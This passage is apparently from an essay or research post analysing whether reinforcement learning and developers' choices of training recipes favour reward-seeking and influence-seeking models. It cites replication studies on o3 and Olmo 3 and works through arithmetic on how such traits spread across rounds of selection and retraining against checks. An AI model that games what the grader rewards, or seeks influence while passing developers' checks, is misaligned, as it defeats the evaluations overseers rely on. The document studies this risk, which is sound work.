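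A simple count makes the prediction plausible. Suppose a training run has 10,000 updates. If they all happen in one environment, every update can strengthen a trick that works only there. If the developers divide the updates evenly among 100 environments, only 100 updates can strengthen each local trick, but all 10,000 can still strengthen a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. This assumes that the habit helps in most of the environments and that learning it in one strengthens it in the others.

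Developers add variety to training because it makes models more capable. If they choose training recipes by performance on many kinds of task, they may also choose recipes that favor reward-seeking, without comparing models on that trait. This would be a second case where a small choice in the outer loop changes what the inner loop strengthens.

The evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is mixed, however. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided more with the grader at later stages of training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been shorter or less varied than o3's, which would fit the prediction, but another difference between the two models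 could also explain the result. The replication was a student project, so it carries less weight than a large study would, but it is a reason not to assume that every run of reinforcement learning will produce a reward-seeker.

### How many rounds a trait needs

If a trait multiplies its own odds by the same factor in every round, it takes the following number of rounds to go from 1 in 1,000 to even odds:

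| Factor per round | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 142 |
| 1.34 | 24 |
| 9 | just over 3 |

The first row is the kind of loop Carlsmith has in mind. With a 5% advantage, ten generations of models would raise the trait's frequency from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.6 in 1,000, and luck would matter far more than selection. A company that runs hundreds of automated rounds could raise it much further if each round inherited the trait from the last.

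The factor of 9 comes from the earlier example of developers who retrain until a check passes, where influence-seekers passed 90% of the time and reward-seekers 10%. If 1 in 1,000 models were influence-seekers, they would make up about 42% of the models that passed three independent checks of this kind. But nearly every model would fail at least one check, so developers who started from scratch each time would need about 580 training runs on average to get one that passed all three. No one will do that with a frontier model, so the limit on what choosing among n candidates can do protects developers here.

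Having few candidate models protects developers much less when they train a failed model further instead of starting again. Gradient descent can then change a single model to fit the checks, without hundreds of candidates to select from.

Carlsmith's judgment therefore seems right about choices among finished models but too hasty about choices that determine what gradient descent rewards. Choices of the second kind can change a model's behavior with very little selection. Meta chose to train on heart emoji partly because they were linked with return visits. Choosing that signal from a few options supplied only one or two bits of information, but training on it then raised the rate of hearts by up to 28%.
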